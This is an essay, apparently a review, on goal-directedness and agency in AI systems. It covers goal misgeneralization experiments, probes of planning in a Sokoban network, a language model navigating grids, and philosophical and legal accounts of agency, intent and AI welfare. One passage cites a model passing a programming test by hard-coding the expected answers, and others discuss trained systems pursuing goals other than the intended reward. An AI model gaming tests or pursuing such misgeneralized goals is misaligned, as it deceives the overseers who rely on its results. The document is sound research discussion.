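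In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization without referring to anything inside the agent. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents or desires the goal. They also require that the agent be able to do what its trainers intended, since otherwise its failure might just be incompetence. In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it can follow an expert that knows the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following the guide and losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, so they didn't attribute a new goal to it.

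These attributions are regulatory models. They are better than those an observer can invent for a lectern, because they predict what the agent will do when someone moves the coin or replaces the guide. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests this formally in a small grid by comparing the hypothesis that a program is heading for some square with the hypothesis that it is following some rule without a goal. The probability that the program was heading for a square was 0.9999 for one that went to the reward's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

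### Whether agents pursue the reward itself

The agent with the bad guide received its reward as an input, but it kept following the guide while its score fell. This is hard to explain if its goal was reward.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a general reason to expect this. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot hasn't been thinking about the button, so the presses don't strengthen any tendency to seek it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it may be able to press it, but nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to.

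Turner argues that selecting agents that earn a lot of reward need not eventually produce agents that aim for reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the room, training favours reaching red things as much as earning reward. Natural selection similarly favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

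Turner shows that reward isn't automatically an agent's goal, but an agent could still come to pursue it. Some learning methods provably learn the behaviour that earns the most reward if they can try every action in every situation often enough. Turner answers that no real agent could try that much and survive. Turner also limits the argument to "policy-gradient" methods, which adjust a network's tendency to act, as in the formula above, and admits not having analysed language models that receive this kind of training after learning from text. This omission matters because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards. If it sometimes reasons about how to earn a reward and then earns it, training can strengthen that reasoning.

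A reward optimiser would also be hard to recognise. A model that passes a programming test by hard-coding the expected answers might be pursuing the reward or trying to pass the test. An experimenter could find out only by creating a situation in which getting the reward and passing the test require different actions.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The critic's estimate in CoinRun shows that a goal-like quantity inside a system doesn't necessarily guide what the system does. Researchers have better evidence about networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by model-free methods, so nobody had built in a model of the game or a planning procedure.

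In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the internal activity of one such network. They trained probes, small programs that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off that square, if at all. It was far more accurate than a similar probe given only the board, so it wasn't simply computing the solution from the board. The predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving, the routes became more accurate.

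They then showed that the plans affect what the network does by altering them. They made levels with a short route and a long one, and added activity that stood for "never" on squares along the short route and for the direction to take at the start of the long one. With this activity added in its last layer, the network solved the puzzle by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time when the routes were for the player, and 80.6 per cent when they were for a box. With random activity of similar strength, the figures were 28 and 4 per cent.

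Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design makes its plans. The network has many "channels", each holding one number for every square. In what they call path channels, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing it to only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

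The network builds its routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere. If two routes from the same box are possible, both can appear in the network's activity until the stronger suppresses the weaker. The erased and suppressed routes are traces of options that the system considered but didn't take. Neither of the two heated rooms had such traces. Taufeeque and colleagues can therefore make a constitutive claim about search that other researchers can test by altering the network's parts.

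The network doesn't represent everything its training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, which favoured short routes. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects the box to the target first, but the numbers in the path channels don't record how long a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. "It minimises the number of steps" is a fairly good regulatory model of the network, but no part of the network that they found compares the lengths.

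They conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning, and that its learned values differ from the training reward. The case for internal planning is strong, but the case for learned values is weaker, since they say only that the path channels resemble a value function in some ways and differ in others. Still, the network represents where the boxes are to go and uses this to choose its moves, which is most of what the representational view requires. Unlike the rat, it can't revise a goal. Its connections no longer change, so experimenters can't put it off its targets as they put the rat off its pellets.

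The evidence about the maze-solving network is less complete. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identifies 11 channels that track the cheese, although the network often goes to the corner instead. Editing one of these channels could direct the network toward a chosen square. The average score for how probable the required path became was 0.647. Editing all 11 raised the score to 0.695, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

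In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a represented goal can be an explicit list of what is valuable or any learned representation that plays a similar role. The paper also points out that a network with the wrong goal may do more damage if it gets better at predicting the effects of its actions, because it will then plan more competently for that goal.

### A language model crossing a grid

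Unlike the Sokoban network, which can have only one kind of goal, a language model can take on a new one whenever somebody types an instruction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to cross a grid to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and reasoned in words before each move.

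The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floor to dense mazes. The model made an optimal move every time on open floor, but only 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right. In grids where a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

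Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The better type of probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and up to 75.7 per cent on grids of 11 squares a side. A simpler, linear probe identified 39.1 per cent on grids of that size. The reconstructed maps usually marked the right squares as the model's position and the goal, but marked neighbouring squares as well. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for each position was on average less than two steps from the true one.

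A blurred map might explain some of the model's mistakes, since a move that is wrong on the real grid could be right on the map. Arghal and colleagues checked each move against both:

| Squares a side | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
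| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the mistakes were best moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Often two of the four possible moves bring the model closer to the goal, so some mistakes would be best moves by chance even on a map with the goal in the wrong place. If the model relied on exactly the decoded map, that map should also predict its moves better than the real grid does, but the real grid predicts them at least as well at every size.

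The model's activity also contains some information about its coming moves. A probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from activity after the reasoning, just before the move, and 41.5 per cent of the time from activity before the reasoning. Guessing would give 25 per cent. For longer sequences, the probe did better before the reasoning, when it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid toward the next move.

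Getting five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time is only modest evidence of a plan several moves long. Random guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but paths through a grid often continue in the same direction for several squares, and a probe that had learned only this would also beat random guessing.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes decoded. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid with a different goal or starting position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing every layer at the text of the grid is close to showing the model another grid. Replacing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model may store the map in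 several places, so that changing one isn't enough, or the decoded map may be a by-product, like the critic's estimate in CoinRun. In Sokoban, researchers changed the network's plan and it carried out the new one, but nobody has yet shown this for the grid-crossing model.

### The useless key

In one set of grids, Arghal and colleagues kept the key but removed the door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. This might look like a second goal, acquired in training, that competes with the one in the model's instructions. Arghal and colleagues suggest something like this, since keys usually mean progress in the games the model has read about.

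The key had only a weak effect on the model's moves, however. In these grids 97.2 per cent of the moves were optimal, so only about two in a hundred were mistakes in the direction of the key. About half of all possible moves would bring the model closer to the key anyway. In another experiment, the model could choose between two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. This shows a preference for the key, but picking it up required no extra steps.

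Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how strong a want must be to count, and the key illustrates the difficulty. On the behavioural view, we would need to know whether the model takes detours to reach the key when something blocks the way, and how many extra steps it will take, because a slight drift toward the key isn't enough.

Another possible explanation is that the model was following its instructions. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, so the model might have fetched the key in case it was needed. Its only goal would then be to reach the goal square, and its mistake would be in how it represented the grid. An experimenter could test this by stating in the prompt that there is no door and that the key does nothing. If the model stopped collecting keys, a false belief would be the better explanation. If it continued, the case for a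 separate tendency from training would be stronger.

### Instructions, training and effort

A goal in a prompt is an input to the model, and anyone can replace it by changing a sentence. Training determines how the model responds to the prompt, and also leaves it with tendencies that the prompt doesn't mention. Examples in a prompt can produce tendencies too. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. The prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. When they asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering, as it had in the examples, although the instruction didn't require this.

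Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models pursue a goal stated in a prompt. A model may do badly because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. To separate the two, they first test each ability alone, then calculate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used them all:

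goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and can measure the blocks only roughly. If random towers average 15 centimetres, full use of its measuring ability would give 17, and it reaches 16.5, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of that ability. The formula gives no score for a stone, because a stone can't do better than chance and the formula then divides zero by zero. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a stone a score of zero.

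Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. When measuring blocks was part of a larger task, no model clearly made full use of its abilities, and every model took fewer measurements than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a statement that it should probably measure each block several times, but it built its towers after measuring each one once. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't bring them up to what it could have achieved.

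The low scores are evidence that the models did not fully pursue the stated goal, but not that they lack goals in general. As Everitt and colleagues point out, training may have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early might be putting little effort into building the tower or trying hard to be brief, and it would get the same score either way. The method also assumes that the model understands how to combine the separate abilities. Judging from the records of the tests, the models nearly always seem to have understood this, though on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

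### How much behaviour leaves open

Even an unlimited record of what an agent does in one setting may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that choose whatever their model of the world predicts will work best. One of their examples is a medical program that chooses between two treatments. The table gives the recovery rates implied by two models that the program might have learned:

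| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Those seen so far, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| Those taking a second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Those taking a second drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

The second drug holds the patient's blood pressure at one level. The two models agree on everything anyone has observed, including how often patients recover at each blood pressure. An observer who has seen only the earlier patients therefore can't tell which treatment the program will choose for new patients, even knowing that its goal is to cure as many patients as possible.

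Predicting the program's behaviour in a new setting is harder if the observer doesn't know its goal. The program may have learned to pursue a sign that usually accompanies recovery, as the maze network learned to pursue the corner. Bellot and colleagues show that without any assumption about how that sign relates to recovery, behaviour in the old setting doesn't rule out any behaviour in the new one. If the observer can assume that recovery produces the sign at least 90 per cent of the time, behaviour in the old setting narrows the possibilities somewhat, but in this example it doesn't exclude either treatment.

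Inferring goals from behaviour can still be useful despite these limits. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in more settings narrows the range of models it could have, and moving the cheese was an experiment of that kind. Their own models are regulatory, since they represent an agent's decisions without claiming to describe how it makes them. Someone who could find the program's prediction for patients on the second drug, and show that it affects the choice of treatment, wouldn't have to wait for such a patient.

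### Which views count these agents as goal-directed

On the behavioural view, the maze network, the CoinRun agent and the grid-crossing language model all have goals, because they reach the same kind of place from many starting points and around different obstacles. The maze network's goal is the corner, the CoinRun agent's is the right-hand end, and the language model's is the square named in the prompt. On the observer's view, the agents also have these goals, because those goals predict their moves in new conditions better than the training reward does.

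On the representational view, the evidence that an agent is directed at a goal is strongest for the Sokoban network, because when researchers changed its plans, its behaviour changed accordingly. The evidence is weaker for the language model. Its activity carries information about the goal square, and its moves depend on the prompt's description of that square, but the experiments haven't identified an internal state that both represents the square and directs the moves.

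The view based on the free energy principle gives no way to tell whether the maze network's goal is the corner or the cheese, since the network usually ended up at both during training.

The biological views depend least on these experiments, and they apply to the newer agents just as they do to the maze program. None of these agents has goals of its own if goals require self-maintenance. If training counts as selection, the CoinRun agent's running has the function of reaching the coin, even when the agent runs past one.

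## Whether goals without intention amount to agency

Even if the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level, it may not be an agent in any sense that matters outside computer science. We can still ask whether running is something it does, whether falling into lava is bad for it, and whether it could ever intend anything. These questions can have different answers. For instance, poison may be bad for a bacterium even though a bacterium never intends anything.

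Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of "agent" in AI research, so the word is little help in deciding whether goals without intention amount to agency. They quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which seems to cover a thermostat. Anthropic's description requires a language model that directs its own processes and use of tools, which excludes the thermostat but also every animal.

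### A definition that a bacterium meets

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions for the most basic kind of agency, none of which mentions a mind. The system must define its own boundary with its surroundings, rather than having an observer define it. It must be the source of its activity. And it must regulate that activity by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet.

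Each condition excludes some cases. A gas in a container is not an individual, because the container sets its limits. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual that needs warmth, but the mother is the one acting to provide it. Someone with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement, but the tremor doesn't follow any norm of theirs.

Being the source of an activity is hard to define, but Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. A person diving off a cliff, for example, uses their muscles to end contact with the rock, and gravity then pulls them down. Being the source can't mean supplying the energy, because wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird's flight. Statistics about what influences what don't help much either, because a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it move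 in nearly the same way for most of the drop.

The norm comes from the risk of disintegration. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, and it can do so only in some surroundings. Swimming toward food helps maintain the body that makes swimming possible. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas's claim that "to be" is the intrinsic goal of metabolism. This account is close to the closure of constraints that Mossio and Bich describe.

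A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends a language model its instructions and a record of events, then carries out whatever action the model's reply specifies. Here is how one would compare with a thermostat and a bacterium:

| System | Marks itself off? | Source of its activity? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, people decide whether the boiler is part of it | Arguably, since it switches the heating | No, somebody sets the dial |
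| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes, it makes its own membrane | Yes | Yes, it must feed to survive |
| Language-model agent booking a flight | No, engineers decide which programs and files belong to it | Arguably, since it picks what to search for and buy | No, the user and the training supply it |

Barandiaran and colleagues themselves assess only the bacterium. The other verdicts follow from their rule that a system is not a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside. Abel and colleagues, however, would say that the boundary depends on the observer's frame.

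The definition doesn't exclude machines in principle, because it treats life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. Suppose a language-model agent sold translations and used the money to rent the computer it ran on. The agent's activity would help keep it running, and it could stop if it earned too little. But even then, the data centre would keep serving other customers, and a copy of the model would remain unchanged on a disc. The definition requires a network of processes that sustain one another. Here that network would consist of little more than the running program and its income, and it's unclear whether that is enough.

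Some bacteria may also fail to qualify as agents. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a part of an organism that regulates by a fixed rule, regardless of the state of the rest, acts as an external constraint and not as the organism's own agency. This is presumably why their example is a bacterium whose metabolism affects how it swims. A bacterium that swam by the same rule whether starved or full would be a doubtful case, and they leave open what to say about reflexes. So the division between agents and everything else may not match the one between living things and machines.

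### Action under a description

Many philosophers of action start from intention instead. Elizabeth Anscombe, in her 1957 book *Intention*, and Donald Davidson, in essays from 1963 onward, pointed out that one action has many descriptions. In one of Davidson's examples, with a single movement, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. He meant to turn on the light but not to alert the prowler.

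For Davidson, something is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description. If a man flips a light switch on purpose and unknowingly alerts a prowler, alerting the prowler is also something he did. It would not have been his action if someone had knocked his arm against the switch. Anscombe identified intentional actions as those for which it makes sense to ask "Why?" as a request for the person's reason, such as wanting to see. Davidson added that the reason has to cause the movement.

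On this view a bacterium doesn't act, because its swimming isn't intentional under any description. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food pellets it has come to dislike is a better candidate for agency, though not for Davidson, who thought that only creatures with language have beliefs.

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a spider moves its legs when it walks, but not when a boy ties strings to them and pulls them in the same pattern. The two cases clearly differ, and few people think the difference lies in the spider's intentions. A defender of the intention view can call the walking "behaviour" and keep "action" for things done for reasons, which makes the disagreement partly verbal. But the example shows that we can distinguish what a creature does from what happens to it without mentioning intention, though we still need intention, or something very like it, to distinguish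 what a creature meant from what it brought about by accident.

The choice between the two approaches also affects which systems can be agents. Tomczyk compares them in *I Act Therefore I Live?* and concludes that groups of people, or people combined with machines, could qualify as autonomous agents under the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but not under the other approach.

### Learning what an action leads to

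Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for a kind of agency that requires neither metabolism nor intention. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour is action if the system learned to produce it in response to an internal state, and learned to do so partly because that state indicates something in the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but a thermostat and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, do not, because neither learned its behaviour.

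Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to label photographs, also passes Dretske's test. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern in the network, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that pattern. Yet the network doesn't seem to pursue anything, since its answers don't affect which picture comes next and its training only compares each answer with the correct one.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system has to learn that an action which earns nothing now may lead to a reward later. Suppose a program can open a door, which earns nothing, and then take a coin behind it, which earns 1. It stores a value for each action, both starting at zero. After opening the door, it moves that value halfway toward the value of what comes next:

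new value of opening = old value + 0.5 × (0 + value of taking − old value)

On the first run, only the value of taking the coin rises, to 0.5. On the second, the value of opening the door rises to 0.25 and the value of taking the coin to 0.75. On the third, they reach 0.5 and 0.875. The program learns to open the door because doing so leads to the coin. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it makes reinforcement learners agents. By this standard, the CoinRun agent is an agent, while AlexNet, the heart and the thermostat are not.

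Like the simple learner that stored one number for pressing a lever, the program needn't represent what it is working for. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) distinguishes systems that search ahead using a model of their environment, and argues that we may reasonably say they act for reasons. That brings them much closer to agency as Anscombe and Davidson understood it, although they might still lack a conscious plan.

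I would expect trouble from programs that plan without having learned.

A hand-coded chess program may search many moves ahead, but it has learned nothing, so it seems to fail a test that the door-opening program passes. Butlin could reply that the designers' knowledge explains the chess program's good moves. That reply is convincing for moves the designers listed, but less convincing for moves that the search found and the designers never thought of.

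### What a chatbot wants

Dennett's view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour is a form of interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply it to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, starting from a puzzle about names. If a language model only passes on what people wrote, as a photocopier does, it is hard to see how it could invent a name for something new and use that name to refer to it. This would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions.

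In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman asked what a chatbot wants if interpretationism is right. If we suppose that it wants to help the user, we can predict that it will answer a French question in French and point out a mistake in a sum. Much of its training rewarded predicting the next word, but supposing that it wants to do this doesn't help us predict what it will write unless we already know which word is likely.

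Role-play makes it harder to attribute desires to a chatbot. A chatbot playing a pirate may threaten to sink a ship, but it usually drops the part if the user asks it to stop. A desire to help with the story explains both responses, while a desire to sink ships explains only the threat. It is also unclear whether desires belong to the network or to each conversation. The same network may be selling shoes in one conversation and advising against buying them in another, and the desires behind these actions conflict only if they belong to the network.

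An interpretationist would want to know whether a model's preferences stay the same when the situation changes. Daily Nous (2025) quotes an assessment that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models. In several kinds of experiment, Claude avoided activities that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical interactions. That is some evidence of stable desires in the interpretationist's sense, but not evidence that Claude feels anything when those desires are frustrated.

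Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction, that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. An interpretationist will reject the second premise, so the argument depends on which theory of intention is right. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish whether a model has internal representations from whether it has dispositions to act, two issues that can be confused in this dispute. They argue that language models do well on the first, but a system could represent a great deal without being disposed to act on it.

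### Goals that a system revises

Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, thinks that recent AI agents need a new category, "synthetic teleology", which is an engineered capacity to generate and regulate goals through continual self-evaluation. On this account, an agent's purpose comes from that process rather than from the designer's intentions, a history of selection or a fixed reward.

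Suppose a shop tells a language-model agent to increase sales. The agent sets itself the goal of faster delivery, finds that sales haven't changed, and tries lower prices instead. It has revised its goal, but it used a standard that the shop supplied. To revise that standard, it would need another standard. The agent's goals could still be its own, because people also get their first standards from evolution and upbringing.

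The view that only self-producing systems have goals of their own excludes the shop agent, as it excluded trained networks. Haidemariam describes agentic systems as self-maintaining and borrows the biological word "autopoietic" (self-producing). But such a system maintains the coherence of its plans, not the computer it runs on.

Synthetic teleology is a constitutive claim, so it needs evidence about how these systems work. Some of that evidence is easy to get from language-model agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that these agents store their goals in a form people can read. An experimenter can therefore edit the stored goal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

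### From agency to moral status

A thing has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe consciousness and "robust agency" as two ways AI systems might come to have moral status. They claim only that there is a realistic chance both that robust agency is enough for moral status and that some AI systems will soon have features that are enough for robust agency.

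Robust agency requires, at a minimum, that a system set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions, which is much more than adjusting to obstacles. More demanding versions also require it to reflect on those states or assess them rationally. An argument that bases moral status on robust agency therefore needs at least represented goals. If goal-directedness in the behavioural sense were enough, thermostats would have moral status, and if the norm that Barandiaran and colleagues find in a bacterium were enough, so would bacteria.

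Representing a goal may still not be enough for agency. The Sorbonne Université lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* present Butlin's dispute with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini about Smallville, a simulated town from 2023. A language model runs each of its 25 characters, using a store of memories and a list of goals. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions.

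Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like these have beliefs and desires on most leading theories of mind. If it is good for an agent to get what it wants, then things can go well or badly for them. Butlin agrees that the characters are agents and that they represent goals, but denies that the goals are desires.

Butlin uses a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which Radioman turns on any radio he finds, though he sees no value in doing so. Something in him combines with his beliefs to make him do it, as a desire would, but he doesn't seem to have any reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that for a system to have real desires, it must also use them in practical reasoning, and it must acquire and revise them in ways that make them fit together, as when frustration leads someone to give up a goal that clashes with others. Smallville's characters fail the second condition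 because their designers fixed their goals, and the characters reflect on their memories but not on what they want.

The second condition describes adults well, but it is less convincing as a requirement for moral status. A newborn wants milk before it has had much chance to revise anything, and its hunger matters. The obvious explanation is that hunger feels bad, which suggests that the newborn's moral status depends on consciousness rather than agency.

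Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against the view that wellbeing requires consciousness. They imagine a being that functions exactly like a person but experiences nothing, and then give it one unchanging experience of a white field. They think it would be strange if that experience made the being's satisfied desires start to count towards its wellbeing. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that these arguments don't show that wellbeing is possible without consciousness, and that they have stranger implications than the view they are meant to refute. Veit would keep sentience as the requirement. If sentience means being able to feel good or bad, the white field is a poor test, because experiencing it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

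A different reply would return to the biological views. The AI-Humanity talk *Desire homuncularism* proposes that complex desires must be built from simpler ones, and that systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and perhaps modern language models, don't really care because they have no "skin in the game". This fits the common reaction that AlphaGo doesn't mind losing. But the proposal needs a further argument that what a desire is built from matters as well as what it does.

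### Grading intent for the law

Criminal liability often depends on what someone intended. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) notes that courts ask whether a person acted purposely and knowingly or was only reckless or negligent, and that it is unclear how to ask this about a model. If a person leaves a controversial decision to an AI system, it is also unclear whose state of mind to examine. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reviews proposals that follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in defining an AI system's intent by its beliefs, desires and plans. These definitions suit older programs built with explicit beliefs and plans, but a trained network has no such list for a court to read.

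Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to grade behaviour instead. By "intentionality" they mean the pattern of conduct from which courts infer intent, not aboutness or consciousness. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective
- foresight of consequences
- volition, or starting things without being told to
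- temporal commitment, or sticking to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence between means and ends

The average determines one of five levels, from level 0 for a score below 1 to level 4 for a score of 3.6 or more. Their hypothetical example is a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses unprompted and suggests negotiating positions. It scores about 3.0, or level 3, so they recommend that the lawyer approve important clauses. They don't want courts to punish the program. They worry that when harm comes from a long chain of actions that no one planned, no one will meet the legal standard for fault, and they want closer oversight before that happens.

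Nobody has yet validated the proposed test, and averaging its scores can hide a risk. Suppose the contract program scores 3 on everything. If its makers reduce its foresight to 0, the average falls to 2.4 and the program drops to level 2, which calls for less oversight. But a program that keeps revising contracts without foreseeing the consequences may well be more dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by recommending limits on long tasks when foresight is low and volition and commitment are high. That advice relies on the separate scores, which are more useful here than the level.

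In *What does it mean to be an agent?*, Naidoo (2023) also wants to grade AI systems for regulators, but rejects the appeal to intention and bases agency on a system's parts and how they are organised. The Functional Intentionality Test is closer to a regulatory model, because it would give the same score to two programs that behaved alike but worked differently.

The score also measures a general tendency, whereas a court usually needs to know about one outcome. Suppose the contract program inserts a clause that ruins the client. It may have misread the instructions, or it may have represented the client's loss and chosen the clause to cause it. The program could score 3.0 in either case, just as the man who turned on the light could be equally purposeful, persistent and coherent whether or not he meant to alert the prowler.
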